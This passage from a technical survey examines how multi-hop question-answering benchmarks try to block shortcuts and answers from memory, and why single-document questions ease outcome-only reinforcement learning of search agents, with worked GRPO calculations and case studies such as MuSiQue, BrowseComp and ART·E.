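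*Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a study of agents that delegate searches to smaller models, used closed-book scores to choose the model that would write its final answers. On the study's 3,869 evaluation questions, DeepSeek's model scored 36.65 EM without retrieval and Qwen3-32B scored 18.58. The paper attributes DeepSeek's score to overlap between its training data and the benchmarks, and chose Qwen so that correct answers would depend on the retrieved evidence. A closed-book score can't show whether a model saw the benchmark's questions in training or learned the same facts from Wikipedia. Qwen was the better choice in either case, though it still answered nearly one in five questions correctly without retrieval.

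Memory looks stronger still when a model gets repeated attempts. *LiveSearchBench* (2025), which builds questions about recent changes in knowledge, compared one retrieval with repeated closed-book attempts on older benchmarks. With enough attempts, memory often matched or beat retrieval on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. This comparison favours memory because a question counts as solved if any attempt is right, and a user would not know which attempt was right. Still, it shows that the model's memory often contains the answers.

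A model can also answer one hop from memory and search for the other. When GPT-5 rewrote sub-questions in the *Hi-Q* experiments, it often filled in bridge entities that no search had returned. A closed-book test would miss this, because the model may still need search to produce the final answer.

For weaker models, memory may add little once search works well. *Hi-Q* tested GPT-4o-mini on 634 MuSiQue questions with and without a rule that every answer must cite a document. Exact match was 47.6 with the rule and 47.5 without it. The rule doesn't fully exclude memory, since a model could recall an answer and then find a passage to cite.

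Strong models may also gain less from prompts to search in several steps. In *Beyond Stochastic Exploration*, Hao, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro with prompts from Search-o1, a system in which a model searches repeatedly as it reasons. They report that these models "do not consistently benefit" from the prompts, so they evaluated the models with ordinary one-search RAG instead. Memory could explain this, because a second search is of little use if the model already learned the bridge entity in training. But the prompts may have suited some models badly, and the finding does not show that the models could do without search, since they still retrieved documents.

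### How much open search helps

Some of these shortcuts disappear in the large corpora that search agents have to use. Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model scored only 38.40 F1 when it had to read ten paragraphs retrieved from all of Wikipedia. Like the bonobo question, other questions with weak distractors may well become multi-hop in an open search.

Failed retrieval, however, explains much of that low score. The model scored 39.12 with 500 retrieved paragraphs and 53.12 when Min and colleagues added the two supporting paragraphs to them. Missing evidence therefore accounts for about half of the 28-point gap between the supplied-paragraph score and the 500-paragraph score. The other half came from having hundreds of distractors instead of eight, and only that half suggests that a larger corpus blocks shortcuts. Even then, 53.12 is high for a model that cannot connect two paragraphs.

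Open search also doesn't make multi-hop reasoning necessary for questions with redundant clues or for plainly single-hop ones. Together these made up 34% of the 100 bridge questions that Min and colleagues sorted by hand. With a sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 43%.

Better retrievers can even bring shortcuts back. A search for the Oberoi question in its original wording has a good chance of returning the sentence about Delhi, because they share many words. *Hi-Q* splits a question only if the passages from the first search fail to resolve it. It split 45.2% of MuSiQue questions and 48.6% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, but only 10.7% of HotpotQA questions. For the rest, the model judged five passages from one search to be enough. Those five may have included both supporting documents, so the HotpotQA figure measures how often a question needed a second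 search, not a second document.

Open search doesn't stop a model from using its memory either. Gu and colleagues measured how much memory helps by writing two versions of the same collection of documents, one about real people and places and one with invented names, and 1,200 multi-hop questions for each. For example, a question about the namesake of Ryan Reynolds's birthplace became the same question about "Derek Veylan". Both require the same chain of facts, but a model can't remember anything about Veylan.

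Without documents, the models scored about 20 F1 on the real names and almost nothing on the invented ones. A single retrieval raised both scores but widened the gap between them by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating retrieval with reasoning narrowed the gap by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively, compared with the test without documents, but did not remove it. When the models received ten documents that included all the supporting ones, they did as well on the invented names as on the real ones, or better.

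In these experiments, memory mostly helped with finding documents. Some of that help came from the retriever, which used GPT-5-mini to index the documents and found fewer of the needed documents when the names were invented. The models' own memory is easier to see in a second task, where they had to reach a target page by following links. Even when the models could read the full pages, 35% of GPT-5-mini's steps and 15% of Gemini's mentioned people or places the model had not yet come across.

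Familiar names may help with reading as well. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia introductions and asked questions about each, with the text supplied. Each question needs only one document, but many require arithmetic or other reasoning. All nine models did significantly worse on the reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names, and the largest drop on any type of question was 15.7%. Gu and colleagues found no such loss when they supplied the documents, perhaps because a language model had written theirs, while *MemoReason* used real articles on famous subjects. When the models in *MemoReason* got a fictitious version wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so the advantage of familiar names seems to involve more than recalling stored answers.

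## How to build questions that need every hop

HotpotQA collected questions without testing whether a reader needed both paragraphs to answer them. For MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues ran such a test before crowd workers wrote the full questions.

One HotpotQA question asks about the famous satirical novel by the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Like the bonobo question, it lets a reader skip a hop, because the supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel. Trivedi and colleagues contrast it with a question that asks only which novel an author was best known for. Its paragraphs mention three such novels, so the reader has to work out which author the question means.

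### When guessing beats working through the hops

Suppose a model completes each hop correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. By doing every hop, it then answers a *k*-hop question correctly with probability at most *p*ᵏ. Suppose it can also answer the last hop correctly with probability *r* without the results of the earlier ones. Adding hops lowers *p*ᵏ but not *r*, so doing every hop is more likely to produce the right answer than skipping to the last one only if *r* is less than *p*ᵏ.

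| Success on each hop, *p* | *p*² (two hops) | *p*³ (three hops) | *p*⁴ (four hops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

If a shortcut works half the time (*r* = 0.5), a model that gets each hop right with probability *p* = 0.8 does better by working through a two-hop question, barely better on a three-hop one, and worse on a four-hop one. A model with *p* = 0.6 does better with the shortcut at all three lengths. Making questions longer without removing the shortcut therefore makes the test worse.

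A model can gain from guessing an intermediate answer as well as the final one. On a four-hop question, it could guess the answer to the second hop without doing the first, then complete the last two hops properly. If the guess is right with probability *r* and each hop succeeds with probability *p*, this works with probability *rp*². That is higher than *p*⁴, the probability of completing all four hops, whenever *r* is greater than *p*². The builder of a test therefore has to check whether the answer to any hop can be guessed.

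### Building MuSiQue

Trivedi and colleagues wrote this check as a condition on a strong trained model *M*. Let *C* be the supplied paragraphs, and let sub-question *q*ᵢ, with answer *a*ᵢ, depend on an earlier answer *a*ⱼ. A question passes if

*M*(*q*ᵢ with *a*ⱼ masked, *C*) ≠ *a*ᵢ for every such link, and *M*(*q*ᵢ, ∅) ≠ *a*ᵢ for every sub-question.

The model must fail a hop both when it lacks the previous answer and when it has no text to read. The second condition guards against questions the model can answer from memory.

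Errors accumulate when single-hop questions are chained, so if 5% of them were faulty, about 19% of four-hop questions would contain at least one fault. The builders therefore discarded any single-hop question for which none of five trained models produced any word of the reference answer.

Two questions could form a pair if the first question's answer was a named entity that appeared in the second question, the second question's answer did not appear in the first question, and the two answers came from different paragraphs. Because two people or places can share a name, three programs checked that both mentions referred to the same entity. Crowd workers later rejected only 8% of the pairs for a mismatch.

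The builders next masked the bridge entity in the second question of each pair, so "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" would become "Who succeeded ___?" They had two copies of Longformer, a language model for long texts, answer it from the supporting paragraph and nine distractors, and dropped the question if the models did too well. Only 26.5% of these second questions survived, so most pairs that looked dependent had a usable shortcut. For the first question of each pair, the builders gave the models no text at all, to test whether they could answer from memory, and 74.5% survived. They did not repeat this memory test on the later questions.

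**Chaining.** The surviving pairs became links in larger graphs of two to four hops, in six shapes. Some are plain chains, and others have branches that meet. For example, one branching question is about when the first McDonald's opened in England. One branch identifies McDonald's as the source of the word "McDonaldization", the other identifies England as the country where the village of Horndean is, and the last hop needs both answers.

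The validation and test sets share no sub-questions, sub-question answers or supporting paragraphs with the training set. Otherwise, a model could learn a fact in training and reuse it in the test.

The builders chose distractors from the supporting paragraphs of other single-hop questions in the pool. They found them by searching with the sub-questions after deleting the intermediate answers. As a result, every paragraph in the set is the kind that might hold an answer.

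Seventeen crowd workers, chosen from 100 candidates, turned each graph of sub-questions into one question. They had to use every sub-question and keep the final answer the same. They earned 25 to 60 cents a question, and the whole job cost about $11,000.

### How well the filters worked

To measure the remaining shortcuts, Trivedi and colleagues trained a model that picks one paragraph and answers from it alone. With equal amounts of training data, it reached a token F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. They then rebuilt MuSiQue, leaving out one safeguard each time.

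| Version of MuSiQue | One paragraph | All paragraphs, no question | All paragraphs and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| No masking filter | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| Random split into training and test sets | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 12.4 | 50.3 |

A model that read everything beat the one-paragraph model by 10.3 points with the masking filter, but by only 1.4 points without it. The comparison is slightly uneven because a language model wrote the questions for the version without the filter. The random split weakened the test even more, as a model that never saw the question still scored 69.5, presumably by recognising paragraphs and answers from training.

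The choice of distractors also affected how well a model could identify the supporting paragraphs without seeing the question. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, such a model had an F1 of 92.0. On MuSiQue, it scored 66.4 with distractors from all of Wikipedia and 0.0 with distractors from other questions' supporting paragraphs.

MuSiQue still has shortcuts. When Trivedi and colleagues reran the masking filter on the finished validation set, 79.0% of the later sub-questions passed, but a model could answer the remaining fifth or so too easily without the earlier hop. People also scored lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA (78.0 F1 compared with 84.5), so part of the drop in model scores may come from awkward wording or faulty questions.

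The scores by number of hops roughly fit the *p*ᵏ argument. The best model, which split each question and answered the parts in order, scored 57.9 F1 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. Treating F1 as a probability gives per-hop success rates of 0.76, 0.78 and 0.73. A model that read everything and answered in one step scored about 42 for each number of hops. Shortcuts would produce that flat pattern, but the scores alone don't prove that the model used them.

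### Paired unanswerable questions

MuSiQue also has a stricter version with two copies of every question. One copy comes with enough evidence to answer it. For the other, the builders picked a sub-question at random and made sure its answer appeared in none of the twenty paragraphs. They could do this because they knew every intermediate answer. Deleting only the listed supporting paragraph might have left the same fact in another one.

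The model has to say whether each copy is answerable. It receives its score on the answerable copy if it judges both correctly, and zero for the pair otherwise. A model that always answers scores zero on every pair. One that decides by coin flip judges both copies correctly in a quarter of the pairs on average, and its answers count only in those pairs.

Under this rule, the one-paragraph model's score on the test questions fell from 35.7 to 2.3, and the best model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8. The labels aren't perfect, since a team member who judged 50 examples by hand agreed with 45 of them. The pairs also work only if the test controls what text the agent can read. An agent that searches all of Wikipedia could find the missing fact and answer the "unanswerable" copy.

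### Invented names

These methods do not stop later models from learning a benchmark's facts, as GPT-5's closed-book score on MuSiQue shows. Gu and colleagues avoid this problem in SynthWorlds by changing the names in the facts.

One method takes a connected set of facts from Wikidata and gives each named person, place and organisation an invented name of the same type. Related names change together. For example, Vancouver becomes Metronis, so George Vancouver, after whom the city was named, becomes Altheon Metronis. All dates move by 39 years, which preserves their order and the gaps between them. A language model writes the documents about the invented world first and then converts them to real names. If it wrote the real-name version first, it might add things it remembered about the real places.

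To check whether the false names hid the subject of each page, Gu and colleagues told a model that the names were false and asked it to identify the subject. They discarded every page it guessed correctly. This check cost $188 of the $372 they spent on model calls. The questions use MuSiQue's six graph shapes, take each fact from a different page and never name a bridge entity.

The invented names make the benefit of repeated retrieval easier to see. Alternating retrieval with reasoning, instead of retrieving once, raised GPT-5-mini's F1 by 13.7 points with invented names and by only 4.5 with real ones. But renaming removes only the help a model gets from memory, so other shortcuts in the questions and documents remain.

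Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSeek*, made a fictional test that is easier to build, called FictionalHot. They drew about a tenth of the questions from six of the usual benchmarks, both single-hop and multi-hop, and had GPT-5 rewrite them around invented entities. Taylor Swift, for instance, became Lila Starling. GPT-5 also wrote an encyclopedia-style document for each new entity, with a new fact as the answer. The team added these documents to the real 2018 Wikipedia to form the corpus for the resulting 5,116 questions.

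A seven-billion-parameter model answered 0.1% of these questions correctly without searching. When the team connected its trained agent to Google Search instead of the prepared corpus, the agent scored 0.3%, all from lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. The invented facts therefore seem to exist only in the prepared corpus.

The scores with the right corpus are harder to interpret. The best agent reached only 6.1%, although it scored 46.9% on Natural Questions and 50.1% on PopQA. A three-billion-parameter version reached 5.9%, and Li and colleagues interpret the similar scores as evidence that the test isolates reasoning from memory. But many of the original questions needed only one document, and finding an invented singer's page shouldn't require much more reasoning than finding a real one's. The retriever may perform poorly on the new names, or some of the generated questions and documents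 may not match. Giving the model the right document would show which explanation is correct. The rewritten questions also keep the structure of the originals, so a HotpotQA question with redundant clues probably still has them.

### Working backwards from an answer

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has questions that are hard because they hide the starting point. Its writers began with an answer and described it through clues that are easy to check but hard to search for. In one question, the solver must name a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations, and that has three authors, including a former assistant professor in West Bengal and someone with a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*.

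People wrote all 1,266 questions. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the builders confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve them. This check ensured that the questions were hard for the models of the time, but not that they required a particular number of hops. For example, each clue in the bread question describes the same publication, so an agent that found it could answer without checking whether any author had a PhD.

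Adding clues to a question can even shorten the search. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained agents in fictional worlds and found that agents given questions with many constraints learned to copy the question into a single query. A rare attribute was enough to retrieve the needed document, so the agents stopped splitting questions into parts. BrowseComp's writers avoided this by keeping their clues vague.

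BrowseComp agents search the live web, where pages change and answers can leak. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the web with a fixed corpus. To build it, the team gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it find a page to support every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. The benchmark keeps 830 of the original questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. To find distractors, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, then ran those queries on Google and collected the results. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents.

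Using the question itself as the search query doesn't work well here. The top five results from BM25, the word-matching retriever, contained 1.2% of the evidence documents, and the top five from the best embedding model contained 14.5%. In the *DetouR* experiments, the same kind of BM25 query found two-thirds of HotpotQA's supporting pages, though from a different corpus.

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus, as judged by a language model.

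| Model | No search | With BM25 | With best embedding retriever | Searches per question with the embedding retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Search-R1, 32 billion parameters | 0.5 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 1.7 |

GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when Chen and colleagues gave it all the evidence, so the difficulty lies almost entirely in finding the documents. Agents that had to search scored lower partly because the setup showed them only the first 512 tokens of each result. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

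The no-search column shows that this design, too, can fail when a model answers from memory. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 and o3 may have been trained on BrowseComp, whose questions and answers are public.

These models date from 2025, and newer frontier models have probably passed GPT-5's 70.1%. Small models remain far behind. In August 2026, *CAFE*, a study of feedback for search agents, reported that a seven-billion-parameter model scored an exact match of 4.4% on BrowseComp-Plus before training and 7.7% after. In *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), the best seven-billion-parameter agent tested scored 2.6% on 200 questions from the original BrowseComp, using Google Search.

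### Generating questions to a set number of searches

SAGE generates questions that need several searches, without human writers. A language model receives a random Wikipedia passage and a target, such as four searches. The model searches the corpus and writes a question with an answer. A search agent then attempts the question four times. The question counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the intended answer, and as hard enough if even the shortest correct attempt used the target number of searches. If the question fails either test, the model receives the records of its own search and the agent's, then tries again.

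In one case, the first draft asked about a book sale by Muktodhara, a publisher that pioneered a national book fair in Bangladesh. The search agent needed fewer than the four planned searches. The revised question described the publisher's founder instead of naming the publisher, and the agent then needed all four.

With targets of three to seven searches, only 18% of first drafts were both correct and hard enough. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons why questions turned out too easy:

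- in 35% of cases, one document held several of the needed facts;
- in 31%, the question was too specific;
- in 21%, one query retrieved several of the needed documents;
- in 13%, the question only looked complicated.

These gaps between facts, documents and searches also make "number of hops" ambiguous, and the generator couldn't predict them from its own search. After three rounds of feedback, 50% of its questions met both conditions. Most of that gain came from the extra attempts, since generating new questions three times without feedback reached 47%.

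The accepted questions took an average of 4.9 searches, compared with 2.7 for MuSiQue and 2.1 for HotpotQA. But the count applies to one agent, one retriever and one corpus. A better agent might need fewer searches, and a weaker one can use many searches on an easy question. The check also discards good questions that the agent can't solve. Among the first drafts that failed the correctness test, Xu and colleagues attribute 54% to failed retrieval by the search agent and only 19% to errors by the generator.

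### The cost in naturalness

Each design protects against a different weakness, and the protection shapes the wording.

| Benchmark | What its construction secures | Example, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Models of 2021 did badly on most later hops without the previous answer | When did the captors of Malakoff reach the region where Philipsburg lies? |
| SynthWorlds | Memory of real people and places is almost useless | In what year did Merith Watts found the institution where Jorith Luque studied? |
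| FictionalHot | The answers exist only in the prepared corpus | In what year did Lila Starling release a certain album? |
| BrowseComp | Leading models failed when people wrote the questions | Which publication on food and culture has three authors who fit these clues? |
| SAGE | One agent's shortest correct attempt used a set number of searches | When did the event that became a certain publisher's book fair first take place? |

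The trade-off between guaranteeing that every hop is needed and writing natural questions is most direct in MuSiQue. The writer can't name the bridge entity, and any helpful extra detail might let a reader skip a hop. The resulting question is a string of descriptions that few people would use, and it often reveals the search path by spelling out the hops. SynthWorlds' longer questions have the same problem. One refers to "the winner" of the Matteucci Medal, which many physicists have won. Its documents are odd too. For example, the invented counterpart of the novelist Robert Silverberg receives an award in 2043.

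FictionalHot stays closer to ordinary questions because it starts from existing ones, including real Google searches. BrowseComp's questions resemble attempts to find a half-remembered article, although most people who remembered a co-author's job would also remember that the article was about bread. People asking ordinary questions tend to include whatever they know, as TriviaQA's quiz writers did, and those extra clues often make a hop unnecessary.

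## Why one-document questions simplify outcome-only training

The questions that test multi-hop search most strictly are also hard to train on. In outcome-only training, a form of reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a question and receives a score only for its final answer. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well, so an agent that almost never reaches the right answer has little to learn from. A question that one document can answer gives a weak agent a better chance of early success, and a failed attempt has fewer possible causes.

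### The Search-R1 recipe

The Search-R1 recipe of Jin and colleagues is a common starting point. They merged the training questions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA to train their agent on single-hop and multi-hop questions together, and they limited each rollout to four actions.

A rollout contains text that the model wrote and text that the retriever returned. Training raises or lowers the probability of each token, and if it did this to the retrieved passages, the model would learn to produce Wikipedia text. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens, so the model still uses them as context but the training calculation skips them. Their seven-billion-parameter model averaged an exact match of 0.431 over the seven benchmarks with masking and 0.343 without it. A three-billion-parameter model gained less (0.303 with masking against 0.262 without) and did slightly worse with masking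 on MuSiQue and Bamboogle.

The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The agent gets no reward for searching, retrieving a supporting document or using the right format. Training maximises the average reward minus a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The training algorithm turns rewards into updates by comparing each rollout's reward with an expected reward. Jin and colleagues' default algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in a rollout. Their alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), instead compares the rewards of several rollouts of the same question, so it doesn't need the second network.

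### What a group of rollouts can teach

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, give the GRPO calculation in its usual form. The model attempts one question *G* times, and the rollouts receive rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. The advantage of rollout *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*,

where *m* is the mean of the *G* rewards and *s* is their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the model's tokens in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

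Suppose one of five rollouts is right. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right rollout has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one has −0.5. If all five are wrong, or all five are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Training software usually adds a tiny constant to *s* to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The model learns nothing about the question from such a group, because the update then contains only the penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting point.

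The share of groups that can teach something follows from the agent's success rate. Suppose again that the agent gets each of *k* hops right with probability *p*, independently of the others, so that a rollout earns a reward of 1 with probability *p*ᵏ and otherwise earns 0. All *G* rollouts succeed with probability (*p*ᵏ)^*G* and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*ᵏ)^*G*. In every other case the group contains both successes and failures, so the share of useful groups is

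1 − (1 − *p*ᵏ)^*G* − (*p*ᵏ)^*G*.

The table gives this share for groups of five, the size that both Jin and Jayadas and their colleagues used.

| Success on each hop, *p* | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

For a weak agent (*p* = 0.3), five in six groups are useful on one-hop questions, but only one in 25 on four-hop questions. For a strong agent (*p* = 0.9), four-hop questions produce more useful groups than one-hop questions, because the agent gets most one-hop questions right all five times. The share of useful groups is highest, at 0.94, when the agent succeeds on half of its rollouts. One-hop questions therefore produce more useful groups than two-hop questions when *p* is below about 0.62, and more than four-hop questions when it is below about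 0.72.

These figures are illustrative, since real hops are not independent. A model that knows a subject well will tend to get several hops about it right. A shortcut to the last hop can also raise the success rate above *p*ᵏ. Questions also differ in difficulty, which lowers the share of useful groups. If the agent always fails half of the questions and always gets the other half right, its average success rate is 0.5, but none of its groups are useful. Applying the formula to an average success rate therefore gives an upper limit on that share.

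Larger groups help with hard questions. Increasing the group size from five rollouts to 16 raises the weak agent's share of useful groups on four-hop questions from 0.04 to 0.12, but it takes more than three times as much computing.

A larger number of useful groups also doesn't guarantee a better agent. When Jin and colleagues trained their seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO, its average exact match was 0.350 with groups of five, 0.363 with groups of three and 0.410 with groups of one. A group of one has no other rollouts to compare against, so GRPO reduces to REINFORCE, an older method that uses each rollout's own reward. The model learned faster with larger groups, but training was more likely to collapse partway through. Stability probably mattered more in these runs than the number of useful groups.

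### Sharing credit between searches

GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in a rollout, so it rewards or penalizes all the searches in that rollout equally. If a rollout with four searches fails, GRPO may therefore penalize three good ones. With only one search, a failure comes from the query, the retriever or the reading of the results.

In the same simplified model with *p* = 0.6, an agent gets the first hop right in 54% of its failed attempts at a four-hop question, and training discourages that first search along with everything else in the rollout. Good first searches still earn more reward on average, because getting the first hop wrong always leads to failure in this model, while getting it right leads to success with probability *p*ᵏ⁻¹. That probability is 1 on a one-hop question and 0.22 on a four-hop question. The benefit of a good first search is therefore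 about a fifth as large with four hops, and the agent needs many more rollouts to distinguish it from noise.

When a rollout succeeds, outcome-only training can also give credit to searches that did not help. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the question is where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. Their trained agent searched for the fragrance and found Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It now had the answer, but it searched for McComb's location before responding. Jin and colleagues interpret this third search as the agent checking its own work. The search may equally have been unnecessary, and an exact-match reward would encourage it either way.

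One-document questions make the problem smaller but don't remove it, because an agent can still search several times for one fact. They also reduce the need for process rewards, which score individual steps in a rollout.

### Writing and checking the questions

One-document questions are also easy to produce in bulk. A language model reads a document and writes a question that the document answers, and the builder stores the document as the source. *EnronQA* (2025) made 528,304 questions with answers in roughly this way from 103,638 emails, about five per email. By comparison, only 18% of the SAGE generator's first drafts were both correct and hard enough.

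A known source also makes reference answers easier to check. For a one-document question, a person or model only has to read that document. For a multi-hop question, they have to confirm every fact and check that each one refers to the same person or thing as the next.

ART·E, an agent that answers questions about an email inbox, was built on questions of this kind. *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt's 2025 talk about the project, describes how the team at OpenPipe, a company that makes training software, generated the questions from real Enron emails, which became public after the energy company collapsed. The team gave a language model 20 emails at a time and asked for realistic user questions that those emails answered. It then filtered out the unrealistic ones, which left about 4,000 questions.

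A question written from a batch of 20 emails may need only one of them. The published question set, *enron emails sample questions*, lists from one to 20 source messages for each question. Of the first 73 questions, 53 have one source message, 17 have two, and 3 have three. Typical questions ask for a hotel confirmation number or the date of a trial.

A question that lists several emails doesn't always require several hops. One question lists two emails and asks when a new weekly report will arrive, but its answer, "8am Monday mornings", is a single fact. One of the emails probably repeats or quotes the other. Another question, about the status of some guarantees, lists three emails, and its answer pieces together a history. If the first 73 questions are typical, ART·E's task is mostly single-hop.

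ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025), a summary of the team's write-up, reports that the agent has tools to search by keyword and date, read a whole email, and submit an answer with its sources. In each training step, the agent attempts 12 questions four times each. A language model scores each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, and GRPO uses the scores to update the agent.

AI Engineer's *How to Train Your Agent* (2025), a written version of the talk, shows the agent's success rate rising from about 40% to 96%. The agent started as a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. OpenAI's much larger o3 reached 90% without training on the task. The training run cost about $80 in computing and took a week of an experienced engineer's time.

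ART·E's training was not strictly outcome-only. Corbitt mentions about eight small extra rewards, including one for taking fewer turns, and the agent received a lower reward for a wrong answer than for reporting that it couldn't find one. But the team's training library, *Agent Reinforcement Trainer* (Hilton, Corbitt and colleagues, 2025), assigns one reward to each finished rollout, so all the searches within a rollout still receive the same reward.

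The team also tried giving partial credit for finding or reading the right email, which was easy because the questions came with their sources, but it didn't speed up training. ZenML attributes this to the model already reaching the right answer often enough to learn from that alone. The group calculation supports this explanation. At a success rate of 40%, up to 84% of groups of four contain both right and wrong answers. If the task had taken four hops of the same difficulty, the success rate would have been below 3% and at most 10% of groups would have contained both, so partial credit might have helped.

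By the end of training, the agent had much less left to learn from easy questions. At a 96% success rate, at most 15% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. When all the rollouts in a group are correct, the bonus for fewer turns can still give them different rewards, but the agent then learns only to finish in fewer turns.

### Training a small agent on MuSiQue

Outcome-only training can also work on multi-hop questions, even for a weak model. Jayadas and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has only 0.8 billion parameters, on MuSiQue alone. Its average exact match across the usual seven benchmarks rose from 0.092 before training to 0.352 in the best run. That run made one pass through the training questions, and the score was still rising when it ended.

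Jayadas and colleagues wanted to know which reward suits a small model, so they kept everything else fixed and compared three:

- exact match, as in Search-R1;
- token F1;
- token F1 with a floor, which gives 0.1 to an answer that shares no words with the reference but is in the right format.

They ran each version three times with different random seeds. Because the runs had different lengths, the fairest comparison is between the best results from the first 180 steps of each run.

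| Reward | Average exact match | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 with a floor | 0.307 | 0.292 to 0.322 |
| Token F1 | 0.305 | 0.283 to 0.318 |
| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.249 to 0.301 |

Training with the exact-match reward produced the worst agent with every seed, even though exact match was also the test score. Jayadas and colleagues suspect the cause is groups in which every answer gets the same reward. A small model is rarely exactly right, so most groups would contain five zeros, while token F1 would still score a nearly right answer above a completely wrong one.

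They did not record how often the rewards in a group were equal, but their other figures give an upper limit on how many groups were useful. Early in training, about 4.5% of the rollouts in the exact-match runs were right. At that rate, at most 21% of groups of five can contain both a right and a wrong answer. In the longest exact-match run, the rate peaked at about 22%, at which up to 70% of groups can contain both. Equal rewards could therefore have held the agent back badly early on and less so later.

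The exact-match agent's behaviour suggests a slightly different explanation: its main weakness was failing to finish. On the multi-hop benchmarks, 22.8% of its rollouts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% for the token F1 agent and 5.0% for the agent trained on token F1 with a floor. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, the number that worked best for all three agents, the exact-match agent was the most accurate. An exact-match reward gives zero to both a wrong answer and no answer, so an agent that is usually wrong gets little training signal to stop.

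The ranking is uncertain. If the reward made no difference, exact match would still come last with all three seeds one time in 27, and one of the three rewards would do so one time in nine. When each run was counted at its full length, exact match came last with only two of the three seeds, so it may just be slower to start. Jayadas and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report, which inflates all the scores. Earlier studies of larger models had mixed results. One, at seven billion parameters, also favoured token F1, while another found it worse than exact match because the agent stopped giving answers.

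On multi-hop questions, token F1 can also reward an agent for stopping one hop early, as with the two Earls of Exeter. None of the three rewards taught the agent to link its hops reliably. In the rollouts that Jayadas and colleagues inspected, the main remaining failure was that the agent didn't identify the bridge entity, which cannot happen on a one-document question. They did not train a matching agent on single-hop questions, so the study doesn't measure how much easier that would have been.

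### Choosing questions at the right difficulty

A developer can change the questions instead of the reward. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model, including a stage of training as a web-search agent. A single rollout in that stage could involve 100 tool calls, so groups with equal rewards wasted a lot of computation. The team began with 36,614 multi-hop questions and filtered them twice before training.

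In the first pass, the model attempted each question eight times without tools. The team dropped every question the model got right even once, about a quarter of the set, because it could have earned the reward from memory. In the second pass, the model attempted the remaining questions eight times with tools. It never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%, so nearly half would have produced groups of attempts with equal rewards.

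These two percentages also imply that the set mixed very easy questions with very hard ones, whereas the simple calculation treats every question as equally hard. If every question were equally hard, failing all eight attempts 15.5% of the time would imply a success rate of about 21% per attempt, but succeeding on all eight 31.4% of the time would imply about 87%. A developer who knew only the average success rate would badly overestimate the share of useful groups.

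The team kept the questions that the model solved one, two or three times out of eight. These are at the hard end of the useful range, so they can get easier as the model improves and still be useful. About 2,200 questions remained, or 6% of the original set.

The agent then trained with 16 rollouts per question. If it solves a question one time in eight, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success 88% of the time, compared with 49% for a group of five. Harder questions therefore need larger groups, and one-document questions let a developer with less computing power use smaller ones.

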